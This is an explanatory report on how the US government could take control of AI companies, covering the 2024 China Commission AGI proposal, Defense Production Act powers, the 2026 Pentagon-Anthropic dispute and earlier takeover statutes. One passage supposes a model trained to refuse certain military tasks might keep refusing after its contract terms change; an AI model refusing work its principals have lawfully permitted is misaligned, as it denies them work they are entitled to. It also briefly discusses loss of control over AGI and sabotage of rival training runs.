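# How Congress could nationalize AI: the "Manhattan Project" recommendation, the law and the bills

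## What the US-China Commission proposed in 2024, and the case for and against it

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The Manhattan Project was the secret US effort to build the atomic bomb during World War II. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were doing nearly all of the leading American work on AI at the time, so the proposal raised the question of how far the government should step in.

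Nationalization would go much further than the Commission's proposal. A government nationalizes a company when it takes ownership of the company or its assets, or takes over running it. The Commission proposed something closer to a very large government purchase with priority access to chips, and the companies would have kept their owners and managers.

### The Commission and its 2024 report

Congress created the Commission in October 2000. Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, says in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and wanted someone to monitor both China and the executive branch. Congressional leaders choose the members. Schumer appointed Kuiken, and Speaker Mike Johnson appointed Leland Miller, who runs China Beige Book, a firm that sells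 data on the Chinese economy.

The Commission cannot make law. It holds hearings, usually six a year, and sends Congress an annual report. Kuiken credits the Commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which targets Chinese biotechnology companies, but a trade-law newsletter, *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, describes its recommendations as "often not acted upon". Congress has not enacted the AGI program.

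For the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, the commissioners heard 59 expert witnesses and received briefings, some classified. The report makes 32 recommendations, and the AGI program is listed first among the ten the commissioners considered most important. All 12 members voted to approve the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of how much each of them cared about AGI. Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the AGI program himself.

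### What the Commission asked Congress to do

The commission recommended, in a paragraph and two bullet points, that Congress "establish and fund" a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Establishing and funding a program normally takes two acts. An authorization permits the program and sets its terms, and an appropriation provides the money. Congress sometimes authorizes a program and then appropriates little or nothing for it, so the program exists in law but does little or no work.

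The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (Some early reports quoted "usurp" where the posted text has "surpass".) These are two different targets, since a system could match an ordinary person at everything and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians. A contract would need to specify which target counts as delivery, and the definition does not settle it.

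The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Federal agencies mostly run on money that Congress provides a year at a time, and the law generally forbids them to promise money they do not yet have. Multiyear authority loosens that restriction. For example, an agency could agree to buy five years of computing from an unbuilt data center, and the company could use that agreement to seek loans.

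In the other bullet point, the Commission asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the most technical part of the proposal and would have the most immediate effect.

### How a DX rating works

The rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which also gives the president other powers over industry. An order for an approved defense program usually carries a DO rating, and the supplier must fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders, which are unrated. Orders for a few top-priority programs, including nuclear missiles, carry a DX rating, and suppliers must fill them before all others. Suppliers generally have to accept rated orders and may not charge more for them than for comparable unrated ones.

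Suppose a chipmaker can finish 10,000 AI chips in March but has three orders due at the end of the month, for 18,000 chips in total.

| Customer | Rating | Order placed | Chips ordered | Shipped in March if the earliest order goes first | Shipped in March under the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | None | December | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Military radar program | DO | January | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
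| AGI program contractor | DX | February | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |

The cloud company ordered first but gets nothing until April. The radar program waits for 2,000 of its chips, although it too is a military customer. The government has not acquired any part of the chipmaker, which still earns its normal price. The Act protects the chipmaker if the cloud company sues over the delay. The chipmaker must also pass the DX rating on to its own suppliers, so a memory maker or a packaging plant has to reorder its customers' deliveries.

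The Commission's wording does not address some limits of the rating system. No DX order takes priority over another, so when two conflict, the supplier follows the required delivery dates. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover chips, memory, cooling equipment and power transformers for every AI company with a federal contract. As more orders are rated DX, the rating helps each one less and delays other defense work more. The rules also bind suppliers in the United States, but in 2024 most advanced AI chips were made in Taiwan.

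### What the text leaves out

The recommendation does not transfer ownership of any company, its data centers or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computers can run. The Commission set no budget or deadline and put no agency in charge. The only official it named is the secretary of defense, and only for the ratings. It also set no security standard for the weights and no safety condition, such as a test that a system must pass before training continues.

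Kuiken told Axios that the program "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission "sort of left that to the executive branch". He cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program, which had both worked through contracts with industry.

He is right about the contractors. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory. But the Army directed the work, and the government owned the plants, the plutonium and the bombs. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then transferred them to a civilian commission. An AI company today would already own its model weights and own or rent its data centers. If Congress wanted the government to own these as well as hire the company, it would have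 to write that into the law.

Kuiken's main reason for the program is that he "would rather have the United States government with this capability" than see China's government get it, as he told Axios when asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. But a contract for computing or for access to a model would not by itself give the government the capability, because the company would still hold it and the government would get only what the contract allowed. Kuiken said less about loss of control itself, adding that there are risks along the way and that people will have to confront them.

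### Whether China is racing

Most of the case for a crash program rests on China. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely read the report the same day and found almost nothing in it to support that claim. Its nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. China's 2017 national AI plan does aim for world leadership by 2030, but Lovely noted that its targets are for the size of the industry and the spread of applications, and a government can want a big AI industry without trying to build AGI. He also found basic mistakes in the report, such as repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The episode reminded him of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet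 lead that turned out to be imaginary.

The thin evidence is odd, given that Miller told ChinaTalk the Commission's staff commonly push back on commissioners by saying, "I don't think you can base that on evidence".

Kuiken's answer, in effect, is that the evidence would come too late. He told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone thought. In January 2025, shortly before the Axios interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones, which seemed to support his argument.

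This argument has some force, because a country cannot wait for proof if coming second would be a disaster. But no finding could count against the argument, since it predicts an absence of evidence. It also supports cheaper precautions equally well, such as better intelligence on Chinese labs and tighter limits on chip exports. And DeepSeek's model showed that a Chinese company could do excellent work with limited hardware, but not that the Chinese state had a crash program for AGI.

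More recent accounts describe a Chinese effort that is serious but has other priorities. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. The Commission's own 2026 report describes China's gap in computing power as "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). This gap makes a sudden Chinese lead less likely but does not rule one out, because anyone who stole an American lab's weights would skip most of the computing needed to train a model.

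### Retaliation and the nuclear comparison

Another objection is that if the United States came close to an AI that promised lasting military dominance, China would have strong reason to stop it. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). China could steal the weights, sabotage training runs through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strike the data centers. The wartime project was kept secret, at least from Germany and Japan, but a giant data center is visible in satellite pictures. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff, which it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each great power can sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Such sabotage would be more likely if Congress had openly declared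 a race.

Kuiken's position implies that China will press on whatever Congress does, so holding back gains nothing. Perhaps a better reply is that the objection applies to private companies too. If Beijing fears American AGI, it has as much reason to sabotage a private lab as a federal program. The program would add a public declaration of intent and military priority ratings that make the work hard to pass off as ordinary commerce. How much difference that makes depends on whether Beijing already sees American labs as arms of the state, and there is little public evidence on that.

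Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes the nuclear comparison, citing the Commission's recommendation and a remark by Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She does find the comparison partly useful, though, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons do their damage directly and governments do not release them to the public, whereas an AI model does harm once many people have it and some of them use it for, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Winning the AI race does little to solve that problem, and Gibbons argues that the government needs time and space to deal with such threats.

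A defender could answer that the Commission borrowed only the Manhattan Project's method of contracts, money and urgency, which fits Kuiken's account. Still, the phrase "racing to and acquiring" implies that one side will get AGI and have it to itself. The United States had the bomb to itself for only four years after its first test. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, with help from spies at Los Alamos.

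### What public money would add

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion to $40 billion in today's dollars, depending on the price index. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned more than $600 billion of capital spending for the year, most of it on data centers and chips for AI. At that rate, they would spend as much as the whole Manhattan Project cost about every three weeks. The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy. In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4 percent of national output, which would be around $125 billion now, still well below the four companies' planned spending.

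AI development therefore does not obviously need federal money. To match the four companies' spending, Congress would have to find a sum equal to more than half of a year's defense budget. The DX rating might matter more than the money, because it would move federal orders for scarce chips and electrical equipment to the front of the line. But the companies most likely to win the contracts are already the biggest buyers, so the rating would mostly delay their own commercial orders or those of smaller rivals. It would not increase the supply of chips in the short run.

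Public money could do more where companies have weak reasons to spend their own. It could pay for security strong enough to keep a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights, or for safety research that would also benefit competitors. It could also buy the government the right to inspect a system and to stop it. The 2024 recommendation includes none of this. Its multiyear contracts would help with one risk that the spending figures don't show. If private investors lost confidence, a company with a five-year federal contract could keep building.

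By the autumn of 2026, the pace of private AI work had become a political problem. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. In those conditions, a federal race would mean paying companies to go faster than they thought wise. The government could write the same contracts to set a slower pace, but that would be a different program from the one the Commission described.

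### The 2025 and 2026 reports

A year later, the Commission did not repeat the proposal among its key recommendations. The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) contains 28 recommendations, of which the commissioners again highlighted ten. The top one calls for a single body to run export controls and sanctions, which several departments now share. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), Miller told reporters that the agencies had set their priorities separately and that such controls should be more than a bargaining chip in trade talks. The recommendations address AI mainly through chips. The Commission wanted Chinese customers to rent the most advanced permitted chips through the cloud, under supervision, instead of buying them.

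The Commission classified its second key recommendation and disclosed only that it concerns "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". USCC's *Recommendations* links it to the chapter on Chinese manufacturing and innovation, but it may or may not concern AGI.

In 2025 USCC applied the idea of a national race to quantum computing. Under the heading "Quantum First", it asked Congress to set a goal of American leadership in the field by 2030, in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science, with funding, new laboratories and a software institute. The commissioners wrote that they presumed China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had urged them to make the same kind of assumption about AGI. Unlike the AGI proposal, the quantum proposal had a deadline and named goals.

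The Commission published its next report on November 18, 2026, with Randall Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights, and another on its use of data. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, counts 30 recommendations, including several on AI. One is for independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, before their use in sensitive settings. Another would require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to show that their sales do not crowd out American needs. The summary mentions no AGI program, though it does not list all 30 recommendations.

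Kuiken's emphasis seems to have changed too. In August 2026, he said that the Commission's most important recommendation was a national strategy for data, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), the Chinese outlet 观察者网's account of a Reuters report.

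## Whether the government would need a new law to take over an AI company

The Commission took its AGI program to Congress because only Congress could fund it. A president who wanted to take over an AI company without going through Congress would face a legal obstacle, the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed a stoppage would put national defense at risk. A few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Little changed in how the mills were run. Sawyer told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States, and Truman's order let the companies keep paying dividends. Truman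 reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The steel companies sued and won, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that the president's power to seize the mills "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". He found it in neither. Two statutes let the president take private property, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. One was Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947, Congress had also considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labor disputes. Black found that Truman's role as commander in chief did not give him the power either, because taking property to keep factories running was a job for lawmakers. He wrote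 that Congress "can authorize the taking of private property for public use".

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and judges now rely on his separate opinion more than on Black's. Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* summarizes his three levels of presidential power. A president who acts with Congress's authorization has the most power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where whether the action is lawful depends on the circumstances. A president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress has the least power, and Jackson placed the steel seizure at this level.

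A president who seized an AI company without a statute would probably be in Truman's position. Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property for defense, in Title II, but it let the title expire in 1953 and repealed it in 2009, according to *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026). A government lawyer could reply that Congress dropped the power as the Korean War ended, long before AI companies existed, so the repeal shouldn't be read as a decision about them. That argument might put the president in the zone of twilight, but the steel case would still be a hard precedent to argue against. What a president could do without a new law therefore depends mostly on which statutes are still in force and how much the government demands.

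### Priority for government orders

Title I of the DPA, the basis for the DX rating, already lets the government demand to be served before other customers, the mildest demand it could make. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that an AI company would have to give the government priority access to the same model that everyone else uses. Agencies already use this power regularly, including for software, but it gives them no say over how the company builds the model.

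But the power is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of the DPA at least 53 times since 1950, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and let them lapse in October and November 2025. A stopgap spending law signed in September 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026) moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, when government funding also runs out. On December 3, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), the Senate majority leader took a first procedural step toward combining another stopgap with the annual defense bill, and the package could also include a DPA extension. Without an extension, the president loses the priority power until Congress renews it.

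The main proposal for a longer renewal is the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026. It would extend the DPA to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present he only has to deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The new condition may restrain him less than it seems to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are usually in force at once. The bill would also set up a subcommittee whose job would be to analyze emerging technologies, including AI. As of August 2026, no senator had introduced a matching bill. Representative French Hill's simpler *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* would put the new expiry date into the House's defense bill without the new conditions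 on Title I.

### New contract terms or a retrained model

A dispute in February 2026 raised the question of whether Title I can do more than give the government's orders priority. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic agreed to that change by Friday.

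Title I lets the president set priorities, require companies to accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he finds necessary for defense. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminum. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, cites research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used that power since. Courts have therefore had little chance to define its limits.

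Suppose the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude model without the contract's restrictions. Its lawyers could argue that the product would be the same, since the model would keep its weights and abilities. Only the terms of sale would change, and the allocation power expressly covers conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no customer a Claude without them, so the government would be demanding a new product.

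That distinction matters because it is unclear whether the DPA can make a company supply something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to write such a power plainly into the law, and did not. Commerce Department rules help Anthropic somewhat. By default, a company may reject a rated order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the department can override both protections. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government, while Charlie Bullock, another lawyer he cites, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk".

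A demand to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a model with different training looks much more like a new product. The government could point to the DPA's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. But under the major questions doctrine, courts doubt that Congress would grant a vast power in ambiguous words. Rozenshtein also compares the demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request. The Pentagon would have a stronger case than the FBI, which relied on the All Writs Act, a law that only fills gaps in court procedure. But Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to build a model expressing values it rejects violates its right to free speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

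In practice the two demands might be hard to separate. A model trained to refuse certain military tasks may keep refusing them after the contract changes, so the Pentagon could get the terms it wanted without getting a model that would do those tasks.

No court has had to choose between these readings. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the label fits badly with the claim that the military cannot do without Claude. He also thought Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behavior. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then. Some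 writers use the term "soft nationalization" when the government increases its control through contracts and orders without a full takeover, and an unclear statute can make this easier.

### Handover of the model weights

With a copy of the weights, the government could run or retrain a model without depending on the company. No federal statute in force was written to let the government demand a model's weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used another part of the DPA, its power to gather information, to make companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called this requirement overreach, even though it didn't make companies hand over the weights. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

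The government could try to order a copy of a model's weights under Title I. But labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models and keep the weights secret, so they could object that they do not supply the item, and that objection would be stronger here than in the dispute over contract terms. Title II would have suited this better. It let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials needed for defense if he paid for them, the need was urgent and he had exhausted other means. Congress had clearly granted a power to take things, though lawyers could have argued about whether a computer file counts as "supplies".

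Seizing the place where the weights sit is another possibility, and three old statutes still allow seizures of some kind.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the government take over a company's facility even when the country is not at war. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (2019), the president must first find that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the old Atomic Energy Commission. The president can then place an order with anyone who runs a "plant, mine, or other facility" able to produce them. If the company refuses or fails to give the order priority, the government can take possession of the facility and run it. For orders above $25 million, the president must first notify Congress and wait 60 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Utilization of Industry*.

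A data center might count as a "facility", but model weights are hard to describe as "articles or materials". A model that the company also sells to the public fits poorly with a purchase meant only for the armed forces, though a special military version would fit better. In practice, the company that refused the order might not own the data center, because AI labs rent much of their computing.

The counterpart in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, is *Industrial mobilization*. "In time of war or when war is imminent", it lets the president order necessary products from any person or manufacturing industry, and seize a plant if its owner does not comply. A government lawyer might argue that military operations short of a declared war, such as those against Iran that Congress was debating in December 2026, are enough. Even so, the statute covers plants equipped to manufacture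 arms or military supplies, or easily converted to do so, so a court would have to accept that training a model is manufacturing. No court appears to have applied either statute to software.

The third statute is section 706 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606). Once the president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control, with compensation to the owners. A lesser national emergency is enough for radio stations. The power plausibly reaches the cables and network equipment that connect a data center to its customers. The statute is much harder to read as covering the model, because a company does not become a communications facility by delivering its product over the internet. The president might be able to use section 706 to cut an AI company off from its customers, but it would be a poor way to obtain the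 model's weights.

### Shares in the company

The government has recently become a shareholder in several companies without a law that clearly allows it. In mid-2025, the Defense Department announced a $400 million purchase of a 15 percent stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. In January 2026, it announced a $1 billion investment in a missile business owned by the defense contractor L3Harris. The companies agreed to these deals, but there is a dispute over whether the department had the power to make them.

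The department has never publicly explained its legal basis. MP Materials told securities regulators that the investment rested on section 303 of the DPA, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for developing production. To show that this wording covers buying shares, a lawyer would have to argue one of two things. The first is that "industrial resources" include services, that services include any effort needed to develop critical technology, and that raising money by selling shares is such an effort. The second is that buying shares counts directly as a way of developing production.

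Press thinks both readings probably fail. The president must personally certify a shortfall in industry before using section 303, and Congress must authorize spending above $50 million unless the president waives that requirement. Press found no public sign of a certification or a waiver. He also argues that if section 303 already let the government acquire interests in companies, Congress would have had little need for Title II. This argument seems weaker than the others, because Title II was about taking property without consent, which a power to buy shares from a willing seller would not have allowed.

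The other possible legal basis for buying shares is the Industrial Base Fund, a pool of money for defense suppliers. In 2025, Congress gave it more than $8 billion, much of it labeled for "investments", and buying shares is an ordinary way to invest. But in December 2025, Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund may take and left out share purchases. The White House had also asked Congress that year for explicit power to buy shares and had not received it, which recalls the proposal that Congress rejected before the steel seizure. Press concludes that the stakes are probably unlawful, though he says the department may have other grounds, such as its flexible contracting powers. A company that receives the money has little reason to sue, but a competitor might, because the department now profits from a contractor whose bids it judges.

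Congress may settle the matter. The Senate's defense bill for 2027 would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy shares, within limits, but would bar using the Industrial Base Fund to buy them. H.R. 7688 would allow purchases under the DPA only if the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms and the government ended up with less than 15 percent of the company. The government would have to sell its shares as soon as commercially feasible. Frontier AI labs have had little trouble finding investors, so few would qualify unless raising money became harder. None of these measures would force a company to give up shares. That would require a separate law, such as the equity tax proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders.

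### Full ownership and operation

No current statute appears to let the government take permanent ownership of a solvent AI company and run it. The plant-seizure laws come closest, but they let the government run a facility only after a company fails to fill an order, and the shareholders keep ownership.

Presidents often turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) when they have no other statute, but it is poorly suited to taking over a domestic company. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. An AI company with foreign investors or customers might fall under this power, but blocking a transaction or freezing an asset does not make the government its owner. IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed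 hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only of property belonging to foreigners who took part. The Supreme Court recently ruled against tariffs that the Trump administration had imposed under IEEPA, which makes courts less likely to accept a broader reading of the law.

Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover, but the government would have to pay the owners. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which usually means fair market value. For a frontier AI lab, that could be hundreds of billions of dollars. The owners could probably claim compensation for the model's weights too, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the clause. It is less clear what the government would owe if it copied the weights and kept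 the copy secret, because the company could still sell access to its model.

Seizing a company without authority from Congress would not be a cheaper way around this. In the steel case, the government argued that the courts need not stop Truman because the companies could sue for compensation later. Black replied that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and the Court stopped the seizure at once.

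| Demand | Existing authority | Need for a new law |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for government orders | DPA Title I, until December 11, 2026 | Only a renewal |
| Same model on new contract terms | DPA Title I, though lawyers dispute it | Unclear until a court rules |
| Retrained model | DPA Title I, on a weaker argument | Probably |
| Copy of the model weights | No clear authority; seizure laws cover plants and networks | Almost certainly |
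| Shares, with the company's consent | Section 303 and the Industrial Base Fund, both in dispute | Yes, for a secure legal basis |
| Shares, without consent | None | Yes, with compensation if it is a taking |
| Full ownership and operation | Only temporary control of some facilities | Yes, with compensation |

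## Earlier takeover statutes and what an AI version would have to contain

Congress would need a new law for any full takeover of an AI company, and its lawyers would probably start from earlier takeover laws. The closest models are the railroad laws of 1916 and 1918, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the 1973 act that created the freight railroad Conrail, and the 2008 housing act under which the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. None of them permanently took a healthy, growing company from owners who wanted to keep it, so none closely fits the case of a leading AI lab.

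### The railroads, 1917–1920

In August 1916, Congress gave the president power to take over transportation systems in wartime. The United States entered World War I the next spring, and by winter the railroads could not handle the extra traffic. Service "virtually ceased", according to the encyclopedia entry *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)*. On December 26, 1917, President Woodrow Wilson took possession of the lines and put his Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of them. Wilson acted under the 1916 statute, whereas Truman had no statute authorizing him to seize the steel mills.

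Congress settled the terms three months later in the Federal Control Act. The companies kept ownership, and the government in effect rented the railroads. The president could agree to pay each company a yearly sum of up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. The government kept any earnings above the agreed sum and covered any shortfall. A company that rejected the offer could take its claim to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government and was not bound by the formula. In the meantime, the president could pay the company up to 90 percent of the estimated amount. Payments totaled just over $1 billion, according to Financial History (2024).

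The act required the government to return each railroad "in substantially as good repair" as before. Control had to end within 21 months of the president's proclamation that the warring countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. But the Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles, so the 21 months had not begun when the Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners on March 1. Setting a calendar date would have been safer than tying the deadline to ratification.

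A temporary takeover of an AI lab could borrow most of these terms, but the repair clause would be hard to apply. A railroad in the same condition after two years could still carry the same trains, whereas a two-year-old AI model is far behind its competitors. To return a lab in equal condition, the government would have to keep it at the frontier.

### Atomic energy, 1946–1954

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to settle who would control the atomic bomb and the production of its explosive after World War II. The act gave a five-member civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. Most of this was already government property from the Manhattan Project. Private owners had a right to just compensation. If an owner rejected the commission's figure, the commission paid half of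 it at once and the owner could sue for the rest. Contractors could keep running the plants under frequent inspection.

The act's restrictions on everyone else went further than the transfer of property. It made private production of fissionable material a crime. It revoked patents that were useful only for producing the material or for atomic weapons, with compensation, and barred new ones. It also defined "restricted data" to cover nearly all information about making weapons or fissionable material. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. In 1954, Congress replaced the act and let private companies own reactors under license, though the government kept title to the nuclear fuel until another act in 1964.

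The exemption for small facilities carries over well to AI. It let private researchers keep equipment that could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. An AI law could likewise exempt smaller training runs and reserve only the largest for the government.

Public ownership of nuclear material would be a poor model for controlling AI model weights. Plutonium is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it. Model weights are a file that fits on a few hard drives. The government could take a copy and leave the company with the original, but it could never be sure that it held the only copy. AI chips are more like plutonium, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. A secrecy rule would also come late, since much of the knowledge behind large models is already in published papers.

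### Conrail, 1973–1987

By 1973, eight major railroads in the Northeast and Midwest were in bankruptcy. More than a fifth of American freight cars traveled over the tracks of the largest, Penn Central. Congress wanted to combine the useful parts of these railroads into one company, Conrail. As the Supreme Court described the scheme in *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), a new government corporation would choose the lines, and its plan would take effect unless the House or the Senate rejected it within 60 days. A special court would then order the bankrupt railroads to hand over the property in return for Conrail securities and up to $500 million of federally guaranteed debt.

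Penn Central's creditors and its sole shareholder sued. They argued that the securities might be worth much less than the property and that the act forced the railroad to run at a loss in the meantime. With two justices dissenting, the Court upheld the parts of the act it reviewed, mainly because the owners could still sue for any shortfall under the Tucker Act, the general law on money claims against the government. Congress could therefore pay in securities of uncertain value as long as the owners could claim the difference in cash. But the Court treated the act as a bankruptcy reorganization. The owners of a solvent AI lab could argue that this reasoning does not apply to them and that the government owes them cash from the start.

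The claim for cash was large. Conrail took over the lines in April 1976 and lost money, and its stock became worthless. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation* (1980), the government first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while Penn Central demanded about $12 billion. The demand was about 24 times the government's figure, even though the property was track, land and locomotives, which at least have a resale value. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*, the two sides settled in November 1980 on $1.46 billion before interest. Federal spending on Conrail's rail service eventually passed $7 billion, by Congress's count, and the government sold the company to the public in 1987.

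### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, since 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, which frees up money for more lending. In July 2008, as the housing market collapsed, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act. It created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and gave the Treasury unlimited power to invest in the two companies through 2009, according to the Dallas Fed's *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform*. On September 6, FHFA placed both companies in conservatorship, in which the regulator takes over the directors' powers while the shareholders keep their shares. Both boards consented, according to FHFA's *Conservatorship*.

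The shareholders received no compensation. FHFA's *Senior Preferred Stock Purchase Agreements* explains that the Treasury got dividends and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock in exchange for its support. In 2012, the agency and the Treasury replaced the dividend, which was usually 10 percent, with payments based on each company's net worth. For several years, these payments sent nearly all the profits to the Treasury. Shareholders argued that the agency had exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 2021.

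Congress set no end date for the conservatorships, which are now 18 years old. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he imagined that "the next year, the year after, we will be tackling the ownership structure" (Mueller 2026, *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*).

Conservatorship is the cheapest way for the government to gain control of a company. But it requires a company in serious trouble and a regulator that already has the power to step in, and AI has no such regulator. If Congress created one, conservatorship could suit a lab that ran out of money while owing tens of billions of dollars for computing.

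### Staff who can resign

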